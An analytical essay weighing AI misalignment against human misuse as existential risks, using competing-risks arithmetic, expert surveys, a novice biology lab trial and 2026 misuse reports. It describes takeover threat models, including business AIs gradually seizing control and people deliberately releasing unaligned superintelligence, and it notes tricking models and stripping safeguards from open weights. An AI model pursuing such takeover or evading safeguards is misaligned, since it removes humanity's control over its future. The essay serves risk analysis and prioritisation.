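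Bob runs a business and is thinking of buying an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it. Such AIs are profitable for the companies that use them, but they gradually gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that if people keep buying them, AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, just as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when their leaders expect climate change to be a massive catastrophe. Eventually the AIs spend all the resources in the universe on a host of thriving twenty-first-century businesses, and the future is worthless.

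Grace thinks this sounds like misuse, because Bob knew what he was choosing and preferred his own success to a long and glorious human future. A strict reader could object that Bob never wanted the future to be worthless and only accepted that outcome in exchange for his own success. It also looks like misalignment, since the AIs' strange values won, but they won only because people like Bob knowingly bought the AIs. For legislators who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident. The future would have been fine if the AIs had cared about what people value, or if everyone in Bob's position had refused. Since the disaster required both causes, it makes no sense to divide it between them by percentage.

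Bob also wouldn't have achieved much by refusing. If a million businesses of equal size (an invented number) face the same choice, his refusal denies the AIs about a millionth of their customers, and he may lose his livelihood.

Bob's AI serves him well for as long as he lives, so he has all the control he cares about, even though humanity eventually loses control. Most pessimists would doubt that a superintelligence would spend centuries advising small businesses before taking over, since they expect a takeover much sooner. But a shorter delay would be enough if buyers cared only about what happened before the takeover.

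### Can pessimists count these cases as misalignment?

Deliberate release requires that no one has control, so the chance of a catastrophe of this kind can be as high as 1 − P(C), where P(C) is the chance that someone does. For a pessimist who puts P(C) at 5%, that upper limit is 95%, which gives them no reason to think the risk is small.

Pessimists can reply that these are still misalignment catastrophes, because the person who released the AI only decided when it would start pursuing its own goals. This reply has merit as a forecast. If a superintelligence's own goals determine what happens next, it makes no difference to the victims whether someone released it out of malice, mystical belief or carelessness.

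The reply also has merit because, by a pessimist's estimates, stopping the malicious person would achieve little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody deliberately releases a superintelligence before anyone else loses control of one (these numbers are invented too). Preventing every deliberate release would lower the overall chance of losing control by half a percentage point if careful developers would otherwise have kept control in 5% of those cases, and by six points if they would have kept it in 60%. So people who are more hopeful about alignment have more reason to worry about deliberate release.

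But calling these cases misalignment can hide the fact that people could still release an unaligned AI on purpose after researchers solved alignment. Careful companies could then avoid disaster, but a person who wanted an unaligned AI could leave out the alignment training. And if pessimists call every disaster with an uncontrolled AI misalignment, their claim that misuse of a superintelligence is improbable becomes partly true by definition, however many people try to release one.

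Existing classifications don't settle whether these cases are misuse or misalignment. *Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on AGI safety and security, groups dangers by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly does things its developer didn't intend. If a thief frees a company's misaligned model, both the thief and the model are adversaries. If a developer sets out to build an AI that will replace humanity and succeeds, the AI is doing what its developer intended, so it isn't misaligned by this definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* avoids the difficulty by treating loss of control as a range from accidental to intentional.

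### Keeping AI away from people who would release it

Better alignment methods can't stop a person who doesn't want to use them, so preventing these cases requires limiting who can get the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies keep dangerous models on their own servers, let customers use them only through a controlled service, and check who those customers are. ChaosGPT's maker used OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have cut the agent off, but nobody can cut off a person who runs a downloaded open model at home. The Singapore Consensus predicts that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview will spread, partly through open models with ineffective safeguards.

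*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the companies that build the underlying models can do far more to limit misuse than the businesses that deploy agents, because the builders decide when to release a capability and who may use it. It also warns that attackers may hijack these companies' internal AI agents to steal models and code. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be legally liable for the harm their AIs do. This would give a company a financial reason to guard its models well, but the threat of a lawsuit won't deter someone who hopes humanity will end.

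Customer checks and defences against theft do little about employees who already have access. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley, says that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may shape decisions for all of civilisation. Companies could screen their staff for successionist beliefs, but this would be crude. Respected scientists hold such beliefs openly with no sign that they would act alone, and employees under suspicion would learn to keep quiet.

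A better precaution is to require several people to approve any step that could let a model out. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the Soviet navy had such a rule during the Cuban Missile Crisis. One submarine could launch its nuclear torpedo only if the captain and the political officer both agreed, and both did. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Joint approval at an AI company would give less protection if many of the staff thought humans should step aside. If the company's leaders thought so, they could release a successor through its ordinary procedures, and only someone outside the company could stop them.

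## How can one catastrophe pre-empt another?

Suppose a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone in 2032. Nobody can then found a world dictatorship in 2035 or release an engineered plague in 2040. Pessimists can therefore give misuse little weight even if they think it would be a serious danger without misalignment, because they expect misalignment to kill everyone first. Medical statisticians call this problem competing risks when they study patients who could die of several causes.

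### Competing risks in medicine

A cancer patient may die of the cancer or of the treatment, but can't die of both. Statisticians model the patient as starting out alive, with one exit from that state for each cause of death and no way back. Each exit has a cause-specific hazard, the rate at which that cause kills people who are still alive. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes these hazards as "momentary forces" that draw a person out of the starting state.

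The cumulative incidence of a cause is the probability of dying from it by a given date. A patient who dies of the treatment in March can't die of the cancer in June, so the cumulative incidence of cancer deaths depends on how dangerous the treatment is as well as on the cancer. Researchers sometimes miss this and treat patients who died of something else as if they had left the study. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that their result describes an ideal world in which the other causes of death don't exist. That result overstates how many patients will die of the cause being studied.

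The same logic explains why removing one cause of death raises deaths from the others. If doctors could cure all cancers, nobody's heart would be any weaker, but more people would eventually die of heart disease because they would live long enough for it to kill them.

When hazards stay constant, the arithmetic is short. Write h_i for the yearly hazard of cause i, and H for the sum of all the hazards. The chance of being alive after t years is e^(−Ht). In the next brief moment, dt, cause i kills a fraction h_i dt of those survivors. Adding up these moments from the start to year T gives the chance that cause i strikes first within T years:

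P(i strikes first) = (h_i / H) × (1 − e^(−HT))

The bracket on the right is the chance that any catastrophe occurs, and h_i / H is the share of that chance due to cause i. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients, gives the general version of the formula, which allows hazards to change over time.

### An invented example

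Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment has a hazard of 0.20 a year and misuse a hazard of 0.02, and that either catastrophe would end human history. The total hazard, H, is then 0.22, and the chance that one of them happens within ten years is 88.9%. Misuse accounts for one eleventh of H, so the chance that misuse ends history in that time is 8.1%. If misuse were the only risk, the chance would be 18.1%. Misalignment therefore pre-empts more than half of the misuse catastrophes that would otherwise have happened, even though the misuse hazard is the same in both cases.

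| Invented scenario over ten years | Misalignment strikes first | Misuse strikes first | Neither strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risks from the start | 80.8% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Misuse removed | 86.5% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Misalignment removed | 0% | 18.1% | 81.9% |
| Misalignment starts after year five | 54.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% |

Removing misuse would raise survival only from 11.1% to 13.5%, because misalignment would still destroy about 70% of the worlds that misuse would have destroyed. Removing misalignment instead would raise survival to 81.9%, even though misuse would then cause a catastrophe more than twice as often.

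This is the pessimists' case for putting misalignment first, and it is very strong given these numbers. But the conclusion depends entirely on the numbers, so a critic who swapped them between the two hazards would get the opposite advice from the same formula.

### Which comes first?

Pre-emption also depends on when each risk begins. The example assumes that a misalignment catastrophe is possible from the first day, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence, whereas people already misuse weaker AI. If the misalignment hazard is instead zero for five years and then jumps to 0.20, misuse strikes first in 15.0% of cases, mostly during those five years, when misalignment cannot pre-empt it.

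The delay also changes which risk more often pre-empts the other. Misalignment would have struck in 63.2% of cases without misuse but strikes in 54.9% with it, so misuse pre-empts misalignment in about 8% of cases, while the reverse happens in only about 3%. With the delay, removing misuse would raise survival by 6.7 percentage points instead of 2.5, and a longer delay would increase that gain.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* challenges the pessimists on the order of events. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, had estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment if somebody built AGI by 2070. The essay argues that people will be able to order an AI to do harm much earlier in its development, so the 15% makes sense only as the risk for a humanity that has already survived that danger.

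The point about order is sound, but how much it lowers the 15% depends on how likely an early misuse disaster is to cause human extinction. If that chance is 2%, the figure falls to 14.7%, which is too small a change to matter much to a pessimist. The essay also argues that a method that stopped an AI from doing harm on a clever adversary's orders would almost certainly stop it from doing harm that no user intended. Pessimists would reject this because a filter that blocks dangerous requests would not stop an AI that does harm without being asked.

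Pessimists who expect superintelligence within two years can lean on pre-emption much harder than MIRI, which allows for a wait of two decades.

### Would the other hazard stay the same?

The 8.1% in the example can be calculated from the two hazards alone, but the 81.9% also requires assuming that the misuse hazard would stay at 0.02 a year if the risk of misalignment were removed. Medical researchers face the same difficulty, because when a patient dies from a returning cancer, they cannot observe when the treatment would have been fatal. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption that such risks are independent "untestable and unjustifiable".

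With AI, the two risks may not be independent, because achieving intent alignment would also help would-be tyrants and terrorists. Suppose it removed misalignment but raised the misuse hazard from 0.02 to 0.05. Ten-year survival would then be 60.7%, down from 81.9% if the misuse hazard had stayed the same, but still more than five times what it was with both risks. Solving alignment would leave humanity no safer only if it raised the misuse hazard elevenfold, to 0.22. The pessimists' ranking therefore holds even if the risks are quite dependent on each other, though solving alignment then brings less benefit.

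The two hazards may also share causes. A company rushing to beat its rivals may skimp on alignment research and on protecting its models from theft. A measure that slowed the company down would then reduce both risks, and its supporters wouldn't need to agree on which was larger.

### Would a misuse disaster be final?

The example treats both catastrophes as final, as people usually do when they compare existential risks. *Total existential risk* explains that such comparisons assume the risks differ in probability but not in severity. This assumption is reasonable when comparing an asteroid that kills everyone with a misaligned AI that kills everyone, but much less reasonable when one of the risks is misuse.

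An attack that killed ten million people would be among the worst crimes in history, but AI companies could continue training models afterwards, so it would not pre-empt a later catastrophe. If misalignment killed everyone else a few years later, it would not have pre-empted the attack either, because the victims would already be dead. Only misuse that killed nearly everyone or permanently stopped AI development would belong in the table. A pessimist can therefore put such misuse at far below 0.02 a year while still expecting some terrible attacks.

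Dictatorship is harder to classify because it could either lead to a misalignment catastrophe or prevent one. Pessimists think a dictator who had a superintelligence built would die with everyone else. A dictator who banned advanced AI for fear of losing power might prevent that catastrophe, though the dictatorship would itself be terrible.

A misuse disaster that humanity survived could change the chance of a misalignment catastrophe. Governments might respond to an AI-assisted plague by restricting frontier models, or they might blame a foreign power and race to build stronger ones. Suppose misalignment is the only final risk, with a hazard of 0.20 a year, and a survivable attack happens after one year. Without the attack, the chance of surviving ten years would be 13.5%. That chance rises to 33.3% if the response to the attack halves the misalignment hazard, and falls to 5.5% if the response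 increases the hazard by half. Either change is bigger than the 2.5 points gained by removing all final misuse in the original example.

A pessimist who cares only about extinction therefore still has reason to think about misuse. One respondent to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a February 2026 poll, wanted people to prepare now for a "shot across the bow", a crisis short of extinction, because the response might depend heavily on what was already in place. Nobody knows whether that response would help or make things worse, and it would be perverse to hope for an attack as a warning.

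### Would the hazards stay fixed?

Estimates of a hazard can also change as people learn more. Suppose someone thinks the misalignment hazard is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.01 a year. If the misuse hazard is 0.02 a year, the chance that misuse causes the first catastrophe within ten years is 8.1% under the high figure and 17.3% under the low one, so this person should put it at 12.7%. After five years without a catastrophe, they should put the chance that the high figure was right at only 28%. Each further year without one would lower that chance, so misuse would deserve a growing share of their attention.

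Pessimists can fairly reply to the last part that if the misalignment hazard is close to zero until somebody builds a superintelligence, five years without a catastrophe before then are no evidence about what will happen afterward. Such years would count against their view only if machines far more capable than any human were already running.

### Working for the worlds where alignment succeeds

One objection accepts all the pessimists' probabilities. If misalignment kills everyone, no work on misuse will have mattered for long. People should therefore judge that work by the worlds in which alignment succeeds, where misuse is the main danger left.

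*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* similarly argues that people should spread their bets across possible worlds and put a solid share on those in which alignment turns out to be easy. Other problems would remain in those worlds, such as keeping AI secure, using it responsibly as a society, and avoiding the torture of sentient AIs on a huge scale. *Extreme power concentration* makes a related complaint, that far too few people work on the dangers that would remain.

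In the invented example, misuse strikes in 18.1% of the worlds where alignment succeeds, more than twice the headline figure. But people deciding what to do today don't know whether they are in one of those worlds, so they have to multiply by the chance that they are. That chance is 13.5%, the probability that misalignment doesn't strike within ten years. Removing misuse would therefore raise the overall chance of survival by 13.5% of 18.1%, or 2.5 percentage points. This is the same benefit as before, because considering the successful worlds separately shows where the benefit falls without changing its size.

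The objection does refute the claim that work on misuse is worthless. With about eight billion people alive, a 2.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would, on these made-up numbers, save about 200 million lives on average. A biologist who can do a great deal about pandemics but nothing about alignment would be foolish not to work on pandemics.

The essay also describes an AI safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would solve itself. Other people kept asking him whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. The essay grants that 1% of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become a hundred times less important. Anyone who thinks a 1% chance is reason enough for an optimist to keep working on alignment has to accept the same argument for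 work on misuse, but a pessimist can still give misuse a much lower priority.

### Where does extra effort do most good?

Pessimists can reply that people have limited time and money, and should spend them where they add most to the chance of survival. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) provide the mathematics in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. If several independent risks could each end humanity, we have to survive all of them, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

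In the running example, humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving misalignment and an 81.9% chance of surviving misuse. Raising the chance of surviving misalignment by one percentage point adds 0.82 points to overall survival, about six times as much as the same increase for misuse, which adds less than 0.14. This advantage nearly disappears when both risks are small. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, adding a point to the lower one helps only 10% more than adding a point to the higher one. The reply therefore supports focusing on misalignment mainly for people who are already pessimistic about it.

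How easily effort can reduce each risk also matters. Elga and colleagues divide the chance of surviving each risk by how much the whole budget would raise that chance, and spend first on the risk with the lowest result. Suppose the whole budget would raise the chance of surviving misuse by ten percentage points. Alignment should then get the first dollar only if the same budget would raise the chance of surviving misalignment by more than about 1.7 points.

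That is a low bar, but a convinced pessimist may think that even another billion dollars of alignment research would not clear it. *A critique of The Precipice* raises the same problem with Toby Ord's book on existential risk, arguing that Ord carefully compares the probabilities of different risks but hardly tries to estimate how much people could reduce them. To keep their ranking, pessimists need another way to reduce the misalignment hazard, such as the worldwide ban that MIRI wants.

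The comparison between the hazards also depends on how people measure progress. In the example, taking 0.01 a year off either hazard raises survival from 11.1% to 12.2%, so equal reductions are worth the same. Pessimists can argue only that the misalignment hazard is ten times as large, which leaves more of it to remove.

Elga and colleagues also ran experiments, including one in which 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. A pessimist might suspect that people who want to give misuse a fair share of attention are making the same mistake. But the model behind these results assumes that every dollar spent on a risk improves the odds by the same amount. In real research, the first few people on a neglected problem often achieve more than the thousandth person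 on a popular one, so it may be wise to spread effort somewhat evenly.

*We're all in this together* gives an extreme version of the pessimists' reply. It describes the future as a race between two engineering problems, one leading to everyone's death and the other to utopia, and argues that money and power are useful only for influencing which is solved first. On this view, even the head of OpenAI would die like everybody else if alignment failed, and would get no better a utopia if it succeeded. The argument assumes that a world with aligned AI would be good for everyone, whoever was in charge, which people who fear power concentration dispute.

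### Karnofsky's reasons in 2023

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put misalignment first, though he was less pessimistic than MIRI. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (2023), he listed several ways advanced AI could change the future for good or ill, including power imbalances between countries, the treatment of digital minds, and harmful early uses such as mass persuasion. He made the pre-emption argument briefly, remarking that the other issues all "seem irrelevant" if misaligned AI defeats humanity.

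Karnofsky also had reasons besides pre-emption for focusing on misalignment. He thought it was likely by default and hard to prevent, but he saw real hope of avoiding it because he expected the odds to improve as more people understood the danger. The pessimists have much less of that hope. Karnofsky was also unsure what to aim for on many of the other issues. For example, it seemed to him very hard to say in advance which digital minds should have rights, and much easier to say that AI systems shouldn't overthrow humanity.

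He took power imbalances more seriously than most of the list. He thought it mattered enormously who led the way in AI, but that this concern was overrated compared with misalignment. In his view, people find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to help everyone avoid a shared disaster, and they are too confident about which side is good. He also feared that common ways of acting on the concern, such as urging American policymakers to compete harder, would backfire.

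Karnofsky called his ranking "far from absolute". It rested partly on which problems other people were neglecting, and that can change within a few years.

### What researchers have said in surveys

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Three scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports the 75 replies. The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%.

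The researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of them gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the classic scenario in which a single superintelligence takes over. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that some of them might still find that scenario just as plausible but now expect another catastrophe to happen first. In competing-risks terms, their hazard for a takeover would be unchanged, but its cumulative incidence would have fallen. Respondents estimated only how likely each scenario was if a catastrophe had occurred, so we can't test this explanation with their answers.

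Respondents to newer surveys give misuse more weight, though the questions differ. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

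The experts estimated that, if organisations and governments carried on as usual, the chance would be 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power and about 17% for misalignment. With practical safeguards, the estimates fell to 12%, 11% and 9%. The differences between the risks are too small to support a ranking, since the confidence interval for the 21.0% estimate alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the three estimates come from partly different groups of people.

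Pessimists could accept these numbers without changing their view, since a loss of $100 billion wouldn't prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, and the estimates only run to 2030. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts had no track record in forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35%, of the chance that a catastrophe kills 800 million people or more by 2030.

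A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not prominent in their answers.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covered people much closer to the pessimists' concerns. Its 59 respondents were about to attend a summit on existential security, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Of these, 43 said the field should direct more or much more effort to the risk of takeover by people using AI. On a scale from −2 to +2, responses averaged +0.78 for that risk and −0.14 for misaligned takeover.

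These scores measure where people want the next dollar to go, so a respondent could consider misalignment the greatest danger and still think it had enough researchers. Some respondents may have assumed that more money for one cause meant less for another, while others voted to expand everything. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people from a narrow circle and recommended essays that promoted work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had moved such essays up the list, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

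Views on misalignment also varied with when respondents expected AGI, which the average doesn't show. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Someone reasoning from competing risks might answer the same way.

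## How much harm can people do with obedient AI short of superintelligence?

Critics of the pessimists point out that the argument from control covers only superintelligence. People already have weaker AI that follows instructions well enough to be useful, and it might help someone kill a great many people before a superintelligence exists. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* suggests that many of the most dangerous capabilities may arrive before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did).

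The pessimists' premises don't contradict this. They can reply that humanity would recover from such harm, that the dangerous period will be short, and that stopping AI development would limit misuse too. How much these replies matter depends on how much present AI adds to an attacker's abilities, and the evidence on that is mixed.

An attacker needs an AI that will obey them. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. But users can sometimes trick a model into complying, and thieves can steal a copy. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose makers have published its weights, the numbers that define it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that small teams with a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply.

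A model's willingness to help can also serve both good and bad users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests without the extra safeguards that the company adds in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

### How AI could help an attacker

AI could add to the danger from biological weapons in two ways. By answering questions and spotting mistakes, it could help more people make weapons that experts already know how to make. It could also help a skilled and well-funded group develop new weapons by doing work that now requires rare specialists.

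*Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes bioweapons as the most worrying new destructive technology because pathogens copy themselves and often spread undetected. It says large companies and powerful governments are more likely than terrorists to control an AI that can invent new weapons, though that could change if models are stolen, tricked into helping or released with open weights.

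AI mainly reduces the skill and labour needed for cyberattacks. An agent can search for software flaws all night, and one person can run many copies of it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic believes lone individuals can now pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. A cyberattack can also be carried out entirely on computers, whereas somebody has to make a pathogen by hand in a laboratory. The laboratory work may stop most amateurs, and one research team has tested whether AI enables them to do it.

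### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

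The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a kind of virus not known to cause disease. Staff gave safety training and stated the goals but didn't explain the methods or the equipment. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

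Only four of the AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%). But the AI users did better in some smaller respects. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI users got that far.

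But the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to find AI less helpful, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues had novices use models without safety filters, so the novices had something close to the obedient AI that critics worry about. Most still failed because neither they nor the models were skilled enough.

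The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI didn't help the novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

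Even modest help could matter if AI also leads more people to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups attempt an attack each year and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 10%. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 13%, and if AI also doubles the number of groups, it rises to 25%. The trial measured how much AI helped people who were already trying, so we can't learn from it how many more would try.

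Real attackers would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants didn't have to do, and some of the trial's tasks were simpler than the real ones. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image to a model. AI has also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

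### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic says a model has reached CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not the higher threshold, CB-2. The model still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, which limited its ability to replace scarce experts. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

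CB-1 is compatible with the result of the laboratory trial, though it sounds more alarming. The models in question are about a year newer than those in the trial, and a company that treats a model as having a capability does so as a precaution, without having seen a novice make a weapon.

Models may be close to CB-2. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human labour. Such tests are slow, which is a problem for a company that releases several models a year. The reviewers knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026.

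For now, protection against misuse depends partly on filters, which also block legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Any company whose filters mostly block honest biologists will be under commercial pressure to loosen them.

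### Breaking codes

Cryptography gives clearer evidence of capability, because outsiders can check whether someone has broken a code. In the two cases below, the people involved announced what they had done, so neither was misuse.

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

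Cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. In a hypothetical case, going from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had put it into use.

RSA, a much older system, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. AI coding agents helped people break that record twice in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude.

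The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. Weis said many organisations with data centres full of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

In both cases an AI far short of superintelligence did difficult technical work for the people who asked for it. An amateur criminal would struggle to assemble the same money, machines and expertise, but a hostile government could do so easily and keep its results secret for years.

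### Misuse reported in 2026

The best-documented cases of misuse come from Anthropic's own report of September 2026, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Ortutay lists spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored propaganda groups among those who misused its models. Anthropic also blocked attempts to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. In one case its systems refused to help with a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to alter the virus in ways that could have made it more dangerous.

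CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes the people Anthropic blocked as scientists. The chikungunya case may not have been a plot, since terrorists don't usually apply for grants and some researchers defend experiments of this kind as preparation for natural outbreaks. It is still a reminder that the people best able to misuse AI in biology are trained biologists, and the trial with novices didn't test them.

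These cases are far from catastrophic, but they give little idea of how much misuse there is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and it can see only what happens on its own service. Its records don't include people who run open-weight models at home.

### Would humanity recover?

Pessimists can accept all this evidence and reply that humanity could recover from the harm, but not from a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone. A plague that killed a hundred million people would be deadlier than the Second World War, but nearly 99% of humanity would survive it. The survivors could develop vaccines, hunt down the culprits and guard against the next attack.

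This reply is convincing for cyberattacks. 80,000 Hours, which wants people to take misuse very seriously, still thinks even the most damaging cyberattack would come nowhere near causing extinction. It worries more that hackers might set off nuclear weapons or steal what they need to make a pathogen.

Bernardi and colleagues describe how societies can adapt to harmful uses of AI by making them harder or more expensive to attempt, defending against those that happen anyway, and repairing the damage. For attacks on infrastructure, they suggest better detection of intruders, shared warnings, backup systems and plans for rapid repair. The HAWK case shows how quickly experts can respond when a friendly researcher finds the flaw first. If a hostile government had found the flaw after people had adopted HAWK, replacing every vulnerable system might have taken years.

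The reply is weaker for pandemics. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) reject the idea that investment in defensive technology could make widely available AI safe. They think some emerging technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. If they are right, pessimists can't assume that defenders would contain an engineered plague before it did enormous damage.

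Even a plague that is hard to contain might fall far short of killing everyone. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, and European civilisation recovered. To cause extinction directly, a pathogen would have to reach remote islands and isolated villages and kill nearly everyone it infected. History is an imperfect guide, since nobody designed the Black Death and an attacker could release several pathogens at once.

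Pessimists can still rank misalignment above misuse even if an engineered plague could cause extinction. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a devastating engineered plague in the coming decades, and that one such plague in fifty would end humanity (both numbers are invented). The chance of extinction by plague is then 0.1%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at 90% should consider it nine hundred times as likely.

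There may also be weapons that nobody has thought of yet. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen human-made risks cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. It notes that some people expect advanced AI to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. If that brought most of Ord's risk forward, humanity could face up to about a 3% risk of such a catastrophe within a decade of that AI's arrival.

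A person who puts the risk from misalignment at 10% would have to take seriously the harm people could do with obedient AI short of superintelligence. A convinced pessimist would care much less about it, and would add that an AI able to do a century's worth of science in a decade may already be too powerful for its users to control.

### Could a smaller disaster weaken the response to a larger one?

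A disaster that humanity survived could still leave it less able to prevent a misalignment catastrophe. MIRI's proposed ban would need working governments that trust one another enough to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them. During a severe pandemic, inspectors might be unable to travel and ministers would have little time for anything else. If one country suspected another of having made the pathogen, an agreement might become impossible for years.

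A cyberattack that stole a frontier model would give another group, perhaps a careless one, a head start in building something stronger. Governments monitoring advanced chips would probably rely on digital signatures to verify which chip sent each report, and an attacker who could forge those signatures might hide a forbidden project.

A disaster could also slow AI down. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a pandemic or cyberattack that closed them would delay the training of new models. Nobody can be confident which effect would be larger. Either way, pessimists have strong reason to prevent the theft of models, because theft makes both misuse and misalignment more likely.

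### Is the dangerous period short?

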